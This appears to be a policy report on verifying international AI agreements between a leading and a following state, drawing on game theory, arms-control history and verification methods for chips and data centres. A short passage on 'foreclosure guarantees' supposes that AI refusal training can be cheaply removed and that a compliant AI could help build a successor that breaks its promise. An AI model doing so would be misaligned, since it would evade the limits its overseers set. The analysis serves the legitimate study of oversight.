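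In the model, two states each have some research capability and decide how much of it to spend on safety, which lowers their performance in the race. The better performer is more likely to win. How much more likely depends on the race's "decisiveness". In a very decisive race, a tiny advantage settles the result. The winner then uses the technology, and the less it has spent on safety, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that harms both states.

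When each state can see the other's capability, the danger depends on the size of the gap. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's level of safety is the gap divided by the enmity between the states, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a state minds losing to its rival. With enmity of 0.9, a gap of 0.9 makes the race completely safe, a gap of 0.45 leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster, and a gap of 0.09 leaves a 90 percent chance.

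Openness can therefore help or harm, because states feel less pressure when they discover a wide gap but cut corners when they discover a narrow one. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare openness with secrecy, where each state knows only its own capability. In their main numerical example, openness is safer when decisiveness is below 6 and secrecy is safer above it. The race is safest, or tied with secrecy for safest, when neither state knows even its own capability, though Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

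Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their progress, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. Credible information about the true gap might have prevented some of that effort. By contrast, the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed a close contest and sped up the American satellite programme. Both cases fit the theory, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and the missile race shows the effect of a false claim as much as of secrecy.

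Inspections under an AI agreement become a concern if they reveal that the follower is closer than the leader had thought. While both sides comply, the information is useful because each can make its own restraint depend on the other's. If the agreement then collapses, the two would begin a race knowing that it was close. By Emery-Xu and colleagues' reasoning, they would take greater risks than if they had never inspected each other, provided that a small lead was likely to be decisive.

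## Whether others will believe a sole verifier

Gan assumes that two countries jointly monitor their agreement and that every finding is true and public. If only one of them can check, the other cannot tell whether the verifier is complying. When the verifier accuses someone else of cheating, other governments have little evidence beyond its word. Even an honest verifier has both problems, because nobody else can confirm that it is honest.

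### When nobody can check the leader

Suppose the leader can watch the follower, but the follower cannot catch the leader advancing in secret. Gan does not consider this case, so the results here extend his game. His payoffs stay the same: 2.5 each if both pause, 3.2 for a secret advance that goes unanswered, 1.0 in a race, and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances.

If the follower pauses, the leader gets 2.5 by complying or a guaranteed 3.2 by advancing, so it advances. The follower can work this out before it signs. If it signed, it would get 0.6 by pausing or 1.0 by also cheating, minus its share of the monitoring costs in either case. It can get 1.0 without those costs by staying out, so it doesn't sign, and both countries race.

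The leader gets a payoff of 1.0 instead of 2.5 because nobody can check whether it complies. Better intelligence about the follower would not help. The leader would gain more by giving the follower a 32 percent chance of catching a violation in time, the same minimum chance of detection that deters the follower.

The follower might still trust the leader for other reasons, such as the leader's own laws or fear of the technology. But a follower with doubts is harder to deter from cheating. If it pauses while the leader secretly advances, it gets 0.6, whereas it would have got 1.0 by cheating too. Cheating limits what the follower loses if the leader cheats, so the leader has to watch more closely to prevent it.

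| Follower's confidence that the leader is complying | Chance of detection needed to deter the follower |
|---|---|
| 100% | 32% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 86% |
| 21% | 100% |

Closer watching also costs more. If the follower pays its usual share and the response window is 12 months, it has to be about 77 percent sure of the leader before it will join.

The exception is a leader so far ahead that it would gain nothing from a breakout. If the agreement leaves the leader with about 69 percent of strategic control, mutual restraint is worth 3.2 to it, as much as a successful breakout. With any larger share, it would comply even without being monitored. But at 69 percent, the follower gets only 1.8 from restraint and could still get 3.2 from a breakout, so the leader would need to catch it more than half the time to deter it. The follower would also have to know how large the lead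 was, including any unreleased models.

### What an accusation is worth

A government that cannot check an accusation, such as the White House's claim about the chips behind Kimi K3, has to consider how likely the accuser would be to make it if it were false.

Suppose other governments think there is a 10 percent chance that a country is violating an agreement, and that an honest verifier detects 80 percent of violations and wrongly accuses 5 percent of compliant countries. In 1,000 such cases, the verifier would catch 80 of the 100 violations and wrongly accuse 45 of the 900 compliant countries. Since 80 of its 125 accusations would be true, an accusation should raise the other governments' estimate of the chance of a violation from 10 percent to 64 percent.

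Now suppose the verifier also alleges a violation in 30 percent of the cases where its check was clean, perhaps because it wants a reason to impose sanctions. That adds six accusations against violators it had missed and about 257 against countries that complied. Only 86 of roughly 388 accusations are then true, so belief in an accusation reaches only 22 percent. Even if the verifier invented a violation in just 4 percent of clean cases, belief would rise no higher than 50 percent.

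A sole verifier's losses depend on how often other governments suspect it of inventing findings. Even if it never invents any, it loses just as much when they think it does, and it cannot easily prove them wrong because the records of checks that found no violations are in its own files.

Others can still rely on the verifier's silence if it sometimes invents violations but never hides them. When it makes no accusation, the chance of a violation falls to about 2 percent, just as it would if the verifier never invented any. If a verifier overlooked its friends' violations, however, nobody could rely on its silence about those friends.

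Belief in a distrusted verifier's accusation rises from 22 percent to 82 percent if an honest ally confirms it using its own, equally good check. Confirmation from an ally that had only read the first verifier's file would raise belief much less.

False accusations also make an agreement less attractive to join. In Gan's example, if a compliant follower still faces a 30 percent chance that a false accusation will end the agreement and start a race, its gain from joining falls from 1.5 to 1.05, so it will fund less monitoring. By his formulas, the agreement can then last only until about month 7, instead of month 18.9.

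### Why an innocent country might refuse inspectors

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why a country that isn't cheating might still refuse inspections that could clear it of accusations. Inspectors who can see enough to rule out cheating may also see how to attack the country or beat it in an arms race.

In their main model, one state might arm in secret and the other monitors it. An agreement requires monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating (which they call the transparency requirement) but doesn't reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to break the agreement and use what it has learned (the security requirement).

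If future payoffs count as much as present ones, the transparency requirement is

(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in one period, and *τ* is the chance that the monitor detects it. *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the monitor can offer these savings as a reward for compliance. *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying.

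With invented values of 5 for *S*, 20 for *G* and 0.5 for *k*, a programme with a 10 percent chance of success requires a detection rate of at least 22 percent. If the chance of success doubles, the required rate rises to about 63 percent. Faster programmes therefore need closer inspection, which is more likely to break the security requirement. When no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the two states cannot make a deal.

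If inspection revealed only whether a state was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect inspection would reveal cheating at once, so the monitoring state would be no worse off than if it had never signed. Coe and Vaynman conclude that secrecy about arms does not by itself explain arms races. States keep their arms secret because they fear what else inspectors would learn.

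The conflict is worst when the banned activity is small, quick or easy to mistake for civilian work, and when it takes place alongside other secrets. AI seems to have most of these features. A data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one serving customers. An inspector who could tell them apart might also see the developer's methods, the model itself or the work of military clients.

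One-way inspection puts all of this exposure on the weaker side, which learns nothing about the inspector in return. The stronger side is also better able to use what it finds. A small state that discovered the weak points of an American data centre might be unable to do much with that knowledge, whereas the United States could use similar information to sabotage a rival's project. If inspection ran both ways, the leader might be more reluctant than the weaker side, because its methods would be more valuable to a thief.

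A country that is weaker than it looks has a further reason to refuse inspections. In 1932 the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far Britain's stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A party that trailed in AI and had exaggerated its progress would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out, even if it was complying with the agreement.

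Negotiators can sometimes reduce how much inspections reveal. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept the proposal either. The resulting 1987 INF Treaty used more limited inspections. At a missile factory, for example, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of permitted missiles.

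### Spying through the UN inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and dismantle Iraq's banned weapons. Governments lent it experts and equipment. On 6 January 1999, two American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to spy on the Iraqi government. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did US use the UN in bid to topple Saddam?*, the Boston Globe wrote that American intelligence had eavesdropped on the units guarding Saddam Hussein.

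UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, denied that his team had spied or helped others to spy, and the United States denied misusing the inspections, as RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) reported the next day. By 18 January, the American position was that the United States had eavesdropped, but only to help the UN find weapons, according to TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999).

The conduct that the Washington Post reported on 2 March was harder to defend. According to the Post's report, as described in Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, American technicians had installed equipment in 1996 that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. They had hidden antennas in it to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. UNSCOM reportedly did not know about the interception, and the messages were unrelated to its search for banned weapons.

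The evidence for this second operation came from unnamed American officials, and the White House declined to comment on it directly. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, claimed that nine CIA officials were in Iraq with an inspection team during a coup attempt in June 1996. CBS News, citing The New York Times, noted that he did not offer proof for all of his claims.

The Arms Control Association thought the reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. But Iraq had already shut the inspectors out, so the reports did not cause its refusal to cooperate. Coe and Vaynman offer better evidence of the cause, citing captured tapes on which Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq obstructed inspectors mainly at Saddam's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which hid weapons programmes and also protected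 him personally. The inspectors had good reason to search these places, but a visitor could also learn there how to overthrow him, which the United States was trying to do.

In March 1999 a UN panel recommended that UNSCOM use the UN's own employees wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. This would make spying harder, but neutral inspectors can calm fears of spying only if the inspected country believes that they are impartial and that no other government has infiltrated them. Butler and Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, worried that the spying charges could hamper verification of future arms control agreements.

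### The American claims of 2003

The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely to end its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended the programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence agencies had nevertheless concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing these weapons. Coe and Vaynman report that the 2002 conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had hidden its work so well in the past that analysts were not surprised to find no direct evidence.

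That reasoning had some basis. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that a programme exists, and that a search would find it only one time in five. A search that finds nothing should lower its belief only from 50 percent to 44 percent. But outside observation can hardly reassure a verifier in this position, so the accused country can clear itself only by letting inspectors in.

Iraq would not open all of them, and senior American officials took this as a sign of guilt. How much a refusal reveals depends on how often innocent governments also refuse. Suppose 90 percent of violators would obstruct inspectors. If only 5 percent of innocent governments would, obstruction should raise suspicion from 10 percent to 67 percent. If 80 percent would, because they feared a coup, it should raise suspicion only to 11 percent. Some intelligence analysts pointed out that Saddam might be protecting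 his regime, but most of the government did not understand how serious that danger looked to him.

Coe and Vaynman argue that without this danger Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. This is a strong claim because it assumes that weapons were Washington's decisive reason for fighting. Their evidence does show that full inspection was possible, since the Iraq Survey Group was able to establish after the invasion, despite an insurgency, that the weapons did not exist.

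By this account, the mistake was closer to a false alarm than to a fabrication. Other governments cannot easily tell the two apart, and either should make them more doubtful of the next accusation. It is less clear how much the Iraq episode reduced their trust. American allies did accept a later accusation, although it took years.

### Russia's 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. After its inspections ended in 2001, each side depended on its own intelligence. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile, now known as the 9M729.

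In November 2018, Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, set out the case that Russia had violated the INF Treaty (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*). The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. According to Coats, Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. He argued that the two kinds of test together produced a banned weapon, even though either might have been legal by itself.

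*Wanted*, a commentary from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, describes the US evidence as probably indirect. To accept it, a government had to believe that both kinds of test had used the same missile and that Russia meant to base it on land. The United States could not prove this publicly without revealing how it knew. Coats complained that Russia kept asking for more information to find out how the United States had detected the violation.

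The United States did give Russia some details. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), they included the coordinates of tests, the names of companies involved and Russia's own designation for the launcher's chassis. Russia denied that the missile existed until the United States published the missile's designation in 2017, then admitted that it existed but maintained that its range was legal. This change of story probably helped the American case, because governments that doubted the United States now had a reason to doubt Russia too.

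NATO had expressed concern for several years, but its members reached a unanimous finding only after Donald Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. On 27 November, the Dutch foreign and defence ministers wrote in a letter to parliament, *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2018), that the Netherlands could independently confirm the violation. *Standoff Over INF Treaty Enters New Phase*, a news report in Johnson's Russia List, described this as potentially the first public corroboration by an ally. It also cited Der Spiegel's claim, based on unnamed sources, that American officials had shared raw intelligence about the missile.

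On 4 December NATO's foreign ministers declared that the 9M729 violated the treaty and that they strongly supported the American finding. Their declaration was also part of a bargain. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty* reports that allies led by Germany wanted one last attempt at diplomacy. The United States gave Russia 60 days to comply, and in return the allies formally declared Russia in breach.

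Second opinions like the Dutch statement can make a distrusted accusation more believable, but the statement's value depends on how independent it was. The ministers did not reveal their evidence. If they relied partly on raw American data, they could have caught a mistake in the analysis but might not have noticed if the data itself was misleading.

Convincing the allies did not save the treaty. Russia still denied the violation, and on 1 February 2019 the United States gave formal notice that it would withdraw. Russia announced the next day that it would leave too. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Missile Misdemeanours* (2019) blamed Russia alone and urged the British government to persuade the United States to publicise its evidence at every opportunity.

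NATO reached its joint finding five years after the United States first approached Russia in 2013, whereas the follower in Gan's main example would catch up in a year or less. A leader that could restart its own programme would not have to wait for its allies to be convinced. But to cut off chips, it would need the other countries in the supply chain to believe its accusation within months.

### How one state's intelligence can help everyone

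A dominant party's intelligence often makes shared inspection work, as it did in Iraq. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) observed that the UN inspectors' success had always depended on intelligence, such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph. By 1999, after eight years of such help, the UN panel reported that most of Iraq's banned programmes were gone. The inspectors' close ties to foreign intelligence services made them effective but also made Iraq's suspicions believable.

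Tips from a distrusted source are still useful, provided inspectors check them independently. In the belief example, an accusation from the dishonest verifier is right only 22 percent of the time. That is too low to justify sanctions, but it is twice the original 10 percent and may well justify a visit. If inspectors with an equally good check of their own confirm the violation, belief rises to 82 percent. If they find nothing, it falls to about 6 percent. This gives the accused country a way to clear its name, which it would not have if the accuser also gave the verdict.

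The tip can come from someone other than a great power. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an Iranian opposition group exposed the government's secret nuclear programme in 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency then inspected Iran and found that it had violated its obligations.

Some agreements have needed no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman point to the naval treaties between the world wars, which limited large warships. Such ships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear about any new battleship from one source or another. Satellites later allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to monitor SALT I, their 1972 agreement on strategic arms, without letting each other's inspectors into military bases.

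These agreements are evidence for relying on national intelligence, but not for letting one party monopolise it, because the main parties could each watch the others. They also covered large objects with an obvious purpose. Spies and satellites may be able to count data centres too, but they would have more trouble finding out what the chips inside were doing.

Good intelligence can also benefit the country being watched. If the United States had been able to see that Iraq's weapons programmes had stopped, it would have had less reason to invade. A follower that intends to comply with an AI agreement may prefer that the leader can verify this rather than have to guess, as long as the leader uses the intelligence only to check compliance.

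The follower still can't tell from this whether the leader is complying. American intelligence can send inspectors to a suspicious site in another country, but few other countries could do the same in the United States. They would have to rely partly on American openness. During the Cold War, American officials thought their open society was easier to watch than the Soviet Union. Today, journalists and unhappy employees might expose a secret training run, so an American leader may face some chance of exposure even without a foreign inspector. It is hard to know whether that chance reaches the 32 percent in the extended game, and it would probably be lower if the work moved into a classified government project.

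## How a dominant party could bind itself and let others check it

A follower that cannot check whether the leader is complying has good reason to stay out of an agreement. The leader could persuade the follower to join by letting it see what the leader is doing. The leader could also arrange to be worse off if it broke the agreement, as the postwar victors Ikenberry describes did when they accepted rules that limited their power.

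Patell and Guest (2026) study the first approach in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They imagine that AI gives the United States a decisive advantage, large enough to threaten a rival's survival. Like the declining state in Fearon's theory, the rival might attack first to stop the United States from gaining that advantage. Patell and Guest ask what could persuade the rival that the United States would not exploit its advantage.

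### What a promise of restraint has to cost

In their game, the leader may be restrained or aggressive, and the follower doesn't know which. The leader sends a signal, such as a public pledge, and the follower then decides whether to attack. If the follower doesn't attack, the leader gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

In an example with invented numbers, each side loses 20 if there is a war. If an aggressive leader exploits its advantage, it gains 50 and the follower loses 100. A restrained leader would gain nothing by exploiting its advantage. If the leader doesn't use its advantage, both sides get 0. Without any signal, the follower attacks if it thinks the chance of exploitation is above 20 percent, because it then expects to lose more than 20 by waiting.

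A pledge solves the problem if breaking it would cost the leader at least 50. Even an aggressive leader would then keep its word, so the follower would not need to know which kind it faced. But not every expensive signal has this effect:

| Type of cost | When the leader pays | Example | Can it restrain an aggressive leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that stakes its reputation | Yes, if the penalty is at least 50 |
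| Sunk cost | Immediately, whatever it does later | Money spent on a show of goodwill | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a joint project | No |
| Reducible cost | Immediately, but it recovers the payment by keeping its promise | Chips left with a third party | Yes, if the deposit is at least 50 |

Sunk costs fail as a signal of restraint because an aggressive leader has more reason to pay them. It would spend up to 70 to avoid an attack, since it would save 20 by avoiding the war and later gain 50 from dominance. A restrained leader would spend at most 20, so an aggressive leader that wanted to look restrained would be willing to match any payment a restrained one would make. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

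A very large penalty could also reveal which kind of leader the follower faced, but only in the unusual case where the aggressive leader preferred war now to leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it feared that the follower would catch up. It would then refuse a penalty of 70 or more. The refusal would show the follower that the leader was aggressive, and the follower would attack.

A leader's intentions may also change. Governments lose elections, and officials may grow more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. Patell and Guest calculate that the follower will hold back only while the chance of a restrained leader turning aggressive and exploiting its advantage is no greater than the cost of war divided by the follower's loss. That threshold is 20 percent in the example.

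This result has been applied to a leader that has bound itself, but it doesn't quite fit. A penalty big enough to deter a leader that was aggressive from the start would also deter one that became aggressive later. The danger is instead that the value of dominance outgrows the penalty. If AI made dominance worth 500, a penalty of 50 would no longer deter anyone who wanted it.

### When a weaker promise is enough

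The figures so far apply only if the leader is certain to gain a decisive advantage. A real follower would be unsure whether such an advantage was possible, whether the leader would get it, and whether the leader would exploit it. Suppose the follower puts these chances at 50, 80 and 60 percent. The overall chance of exploitation is then 24 percent, high enough that it attacks. If the leader's promises lower the third chance from 60 to 45 percent, the overall chance falls to 18 percent and the follower waits. If the follower were certain of the first two, the promises would have to lower the third to 20 percent to prevent an attack.

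Patell and Guest therefore think that restraint could work in realistic conditions even though no single measure is convincing. The promises may not have to last forever, because a follower that expects to catch up in five years needs reassurance only until then.

The same uncertainty can make restraint harder to start. An American government that doubted it would ever have a decisive advantage might see no reason to accept limits on exploiting one. Some measures could also alarm the follower. If the Pentagon announced special rules for weapons designed by AI, a rival might conclude that such weapons were nearly ready.

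### What a leader could put at stake

A dominant party could stake its reputation on keeping an agreement, but the fear of losing that reputation may be weakest when it is most needed. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival if the United States gained from it, and a dominant United States might no longer need other countries' goodwill.

Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising signals because they don't depend on anyone's disapproval. The leader could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the leader broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Chips work better than money here because they could stay abroad indefinitely and still be useful, whereas a leader that expected its money back on a certain date could wait for it and then attack.

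It is hard to say how many chips the leader would need to deposit, because an amount that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made far richer. The leader might also retake its chips by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time, before the host could destroy the chips.

The deposit also deters a leader only while the leader needs the chips. Once AI had helped design a new weapon, the leader could build and use it without the chips. Someone would also have to decide whether the leader had broken its promise, or the host could seize the chips on a false accusation. In Patell and Guest's model, the leader loses its deposit even if the follower attacks first, so a real agreement would presumably need a different rule.

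A more drastic option would punish the leader automatically, for instance by cutting power to its military data centres if sensors detected that it had launched a first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a partly automatic penalty. If a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic penalty avoids arguments about whether to respond, but it gives rivals a reason to fake the evidence that triggers it.

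The leader could instead try to make exploitation impossible. It might build weapons that work only after an enemy attacks, called active shields, or AI systems that refuse to help threaten another country's survival. Patell and Guest call such steps foreclosure guarantees. If they worked, they would reassure the follower completely, but they face several problems:

- Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse harmful requests reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its training to refuse.
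- An AI system that only does ordinary research may still make discoveries that the leader can turn into weapons.
- A system that keeps its promise might help to build a successor that does not.
- Active shields would reassure a follower only if they made up a large part of the leader's arsenal, and both sides would have a reason to deceive the sensors.

A weapon that switches itself off outside a permitted area would be easier to build than one that has to recognise an attack, because it only has to determine its own location.

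Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept the most ambitious measures today. In the near term, it could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI systems should behave, and strengthen Congress's control over the use of force. The wording would matter. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered a strike by autonomous weapons that involved no soldiers and was over in an hour.

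### What outsiders could verify

Most of these measures reassure a follower only if it can check that the leader's known AI systems behave as promised and that the leader has no others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in a similar way. A verifier has to check that each party used its declared computing power as it claims and within the rules, then look for undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres.

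The prospects depend on the type of agreement. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report that the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative published in July 2025, compare what states could verify immediately with what they could verify after five years of serious effort:

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today | Verifiable after five years' effort |
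|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate possible misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate possible misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

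The change in the fifth row matters most for limits on development. Harack and colleagues propose making it by installing specialised monitoring devices in data centres and building a shared data centre that each side has inspected and trusts. In outline, the devices would record what the chips did, and the shared centre would check the records without revealing the secrets in them.

Their forecast is more impressive because they assume unfavourable conditions. Developers can spread training across many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty may have to cover. But the forecast also depends on governments making the effort, and engineering cannot make a reluctant government let the devices in.

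The main methods differ in what they reveal and how soon states could use them:

| Method | What the verifier learns | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | How many chips a party has and where they are | The size and location of data centres, including military ones | Sales records and intelligence help now, but hidden chips are hard to rule out |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the declared equipment is there and the monitoring devices are intact | Layout, security and perhaps customers | Visits could start soon, but reveal little about computing |
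| Checks on declared workloads | Whether the chips ran what their owner claims | Models, data and code, unless the checking system protects them | Needs several years of development and testing |
| Personnel-based methods | What employees know about plans and projects | Potentially anything employees know | Could start soonest, with uncertain results |

### Counting chips and entering data centres

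Scher and colleagues' draft treaty relies on tracking chips because its parties would not trust one another. The chip count would have to be very accurate. In a country with 100,000 chips, an error of only 1 percent would leave 1,000 untracked, and 1,000 H100s running at full speed would reach the treaty's limit on training in about 12 days.

Inspectors can compare the chips in a data centre with the owner's declaration. But without special tools, they can learn almost nothing about what the chips are computing, so visits are useful mainly for installing those tools and checking them for tampering. Some laboratories have promised to let outside evaluators work among their staff. These evaluators would have more time than visiting inspectors to notice things, but they would also see more of the laboratory's secrets.

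### Checking what the chips did

A data centre's owner could report what it had run. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by United Nations advisers, explains that such reports cannot replace outside oversight. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to check the reports.

Security features inside a chip could record what it does. This would give the verifier the fullest view, but only if the verifier trusted the chip's manufacturer, and owners might have to replace chips whose security was too weak. Alternatively, a device attached to the cables between chips could copy the data that passes through, and the verifier would look for anything that did not fit the declared work. Sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, could also be used to estimate how much computing took place, and the declared jobs should add up to that total.

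A verifier cannot confirm from power readings that a job was what its owner claimed, so it would also repeat parts of the job. The owner would hand over the code, the data and saved copies of the model from different stages of training. A trusted computer would start from one saved copy, repeat the next few training steps, and check whether the result matched the next saved copy.

The verifier would need to repeat only a random sample of the training steps. If the owner had falsified 5 percent of the steps, 20 randomly chosen steps would include at least one false one 64 percent of the time. A small computer could therefore check a very large training run. Researchers still have to deal with harmless differences between repeated runs, and with code or data that a cheater designs to pass the check.

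A commentary in Lawfare describes how a developer could submit to these checks without handing its most valuable secrets to a rival. The developer runs an agreed program on its private data, and cryptography proves to the other side that it used the right program and data. The other side sees only the answer, for example that a training run stayed within the limit. Some recent Nvidia chips can already protect data while processing it, but only on a limited scale. To protect military secrets, states would need much stronger security in the data centres themselves.

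### Asking the people who work there

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so Baker and colleagues think they could be ready first. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If each of 100 employees had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a secret project, the chance of at least one report would be 63 percent. With 20 employees, it would be only 18 percent. If AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer employees, leaving fewer people who might expose it.

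These methods may also work less well in authoritarian states, where an employee who reports a violation may fear for their family. Baker and colleagues consider ways to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, but a government that wanted to cheat would have an incentive to undermine those protections.

They add intelligence work to these two methods and the three technical ones, for six layers in total. Each layer should eventually be able to verify compliance mostly by itself, but even weak layers can help when combined. In Gan's main example, a 32 percent chance of timely detection deterred cheating. Three independent methods with a 12 percent chance each would together give about the same chance.

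But verification methods can be less independent than they seem. Whistleblowing, interviews and much intelligence work all depend on people who know about the violation, so a small, loyal team could defeat all three at once. Technical methods depend on equipment, so a regime that combined one with a personnel-based method would probably be harder to cheat than one that used two methods of the same kind.

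### Whether a weaker party could do the checking

A state can count chips, read a power meter, interview employees and repeat small parts of a training run without having a frontier model. It needs engineers who can examine the monitoring devices, a modest computing cluster that it trusts, and the right to enter the leader's sites. Followers can acquire the engineers and the cluster much more easily than they can build a leading AI industry, but access to the sites depends on the leader.

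Intelligence work and chips that monitor themselves still favour the leader. A Chinese verifier would have to consider whether an American chip contained a hidden flaw that let its owner falsify the record. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing a scan of the finished chip with its published design, but this is not yet practical. A follower would probably find it easier to trust separate devices that both sides had designed and tested.

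Verification would place different burdens on the two sides. An error of 0.1 percent in counting a leader's million H100s could hide 1,000 chips, as many as an error of 1 percent could hide among a follower's 100,000. For the same assurance, the follower would therefore need a count of the leader's chips ten times as accurate as the leader's count of the follower's chips. The leader would also have more data centres to open to inspection.

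Proving that something does not exist is harder still. Finding one secret data centre would show that a party has cheated, but no single inspection can show that it has none. Harack and colleagues call this burden of proof asymmetric. Every party faces it, but it is greatest for a large country with many places to hide a data centre and a reputation for secret programmes.

A leader might correctly object that equal inspection rights would burden it more than anyone else. It could ask for something in return, such as closer inspection of the follower's chip imports. But it could not avoid the extra burden and still offer the follower the same assurance that the follower gives it.

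### Rules built into the hardware

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) are meant to prevent some violations, whereas monitoring detects them after they have begun. The basic design places a second processor beside each AI chip and encloses both in a tamper-resistant case. The second processor has access to the data and instructions that pass in and out of the chip. It can keep a record for a verifier, or stop the chip if a job breaks an agreed rule, such as a limit on the size of a training run.

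A device of this kind would bind a leader more firmly than a promise, because the leader's own chips would not run the forbidden work. Patell and Guest cite the developers' estimate that the technology might still need several years. Baker and colleagues think that versions that only tap the connections between chips could be added to existing hardware, but that the strongest versions would need new components.

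"Flexible" means the parties can change the rules after installing the devices. AI changes quickly, so a fixed limit might soon become pointless or needlessly strict. But whoever can change the rules also controls the chips. If the American government alone could approve an update, it could shut down a follower's data centres during an unrelated dispute.

The processor can instead reject any update that lacks approval from several parties. If the United States and China both had to approve each update, neither could use the devices against the other, but either could block a change that the other urgently needed. If approval from any two of three parties were enough, updates would be easier to pass, but two parties could combine against the third. Baker and colleagues recommend shared approval for any verification tool that can also enforce rules, since such tools could otherwise concentrate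 power.

Shared approval does not restrain a country that makes its own chips, because it can build new ones without the device. If its computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, then after one year three-quarters of that power would come from chips less than a year old. If the country left the device off those chips, it could soon do without the older ones. A follower that imports all its chips cannot do this, so a system with the same formal rules for both sides may bind only the weaker one.

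Inspectors at chip factories could make this kind of exit visible. Few factories make advanced chips, and they are hard to hide, so this may be the easiest place for a follower to watch the leader. The follower would still have only as long to respond as the leader took to make, install and use the new chips.

### How nuclear agreements share the checking

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows how weaker states can share in verification without technology of their own. The treaty calls for a network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories around the world. The stations monitor the ground, oceans and air for shock waves, and sample the air for radioactive traces of an explosion. They send their data to a centre in Vienna, which gives all member states access to the raw measurements and its own analysis.

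A small country can therefore check an American accusation against measurements that the United States did not control. The centre supplies the evidence and leaves governments to judge whether a country has violated the treaty. Governments can also use their own intelligence. The network detected all six of the nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017.

The treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. The network operates anyway, but members cannot use the treaty's on-site inspections, which would help settle doubtful cases. The treaty's history suggests that powerful states will accept shared measurements more readily than a duty to admit inspectors.

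AI training would be harder to monitor than nuclear tests. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries, whereas a training run leaves few traces outside the data centre. States would have to place instruments on one another's territory, and the raw data might expose commercial or military secrets. They could still copy the nuclear monitoring rule that every member receives the same results at the same time, which would stop a dominant party from choosing which findings to reveal.

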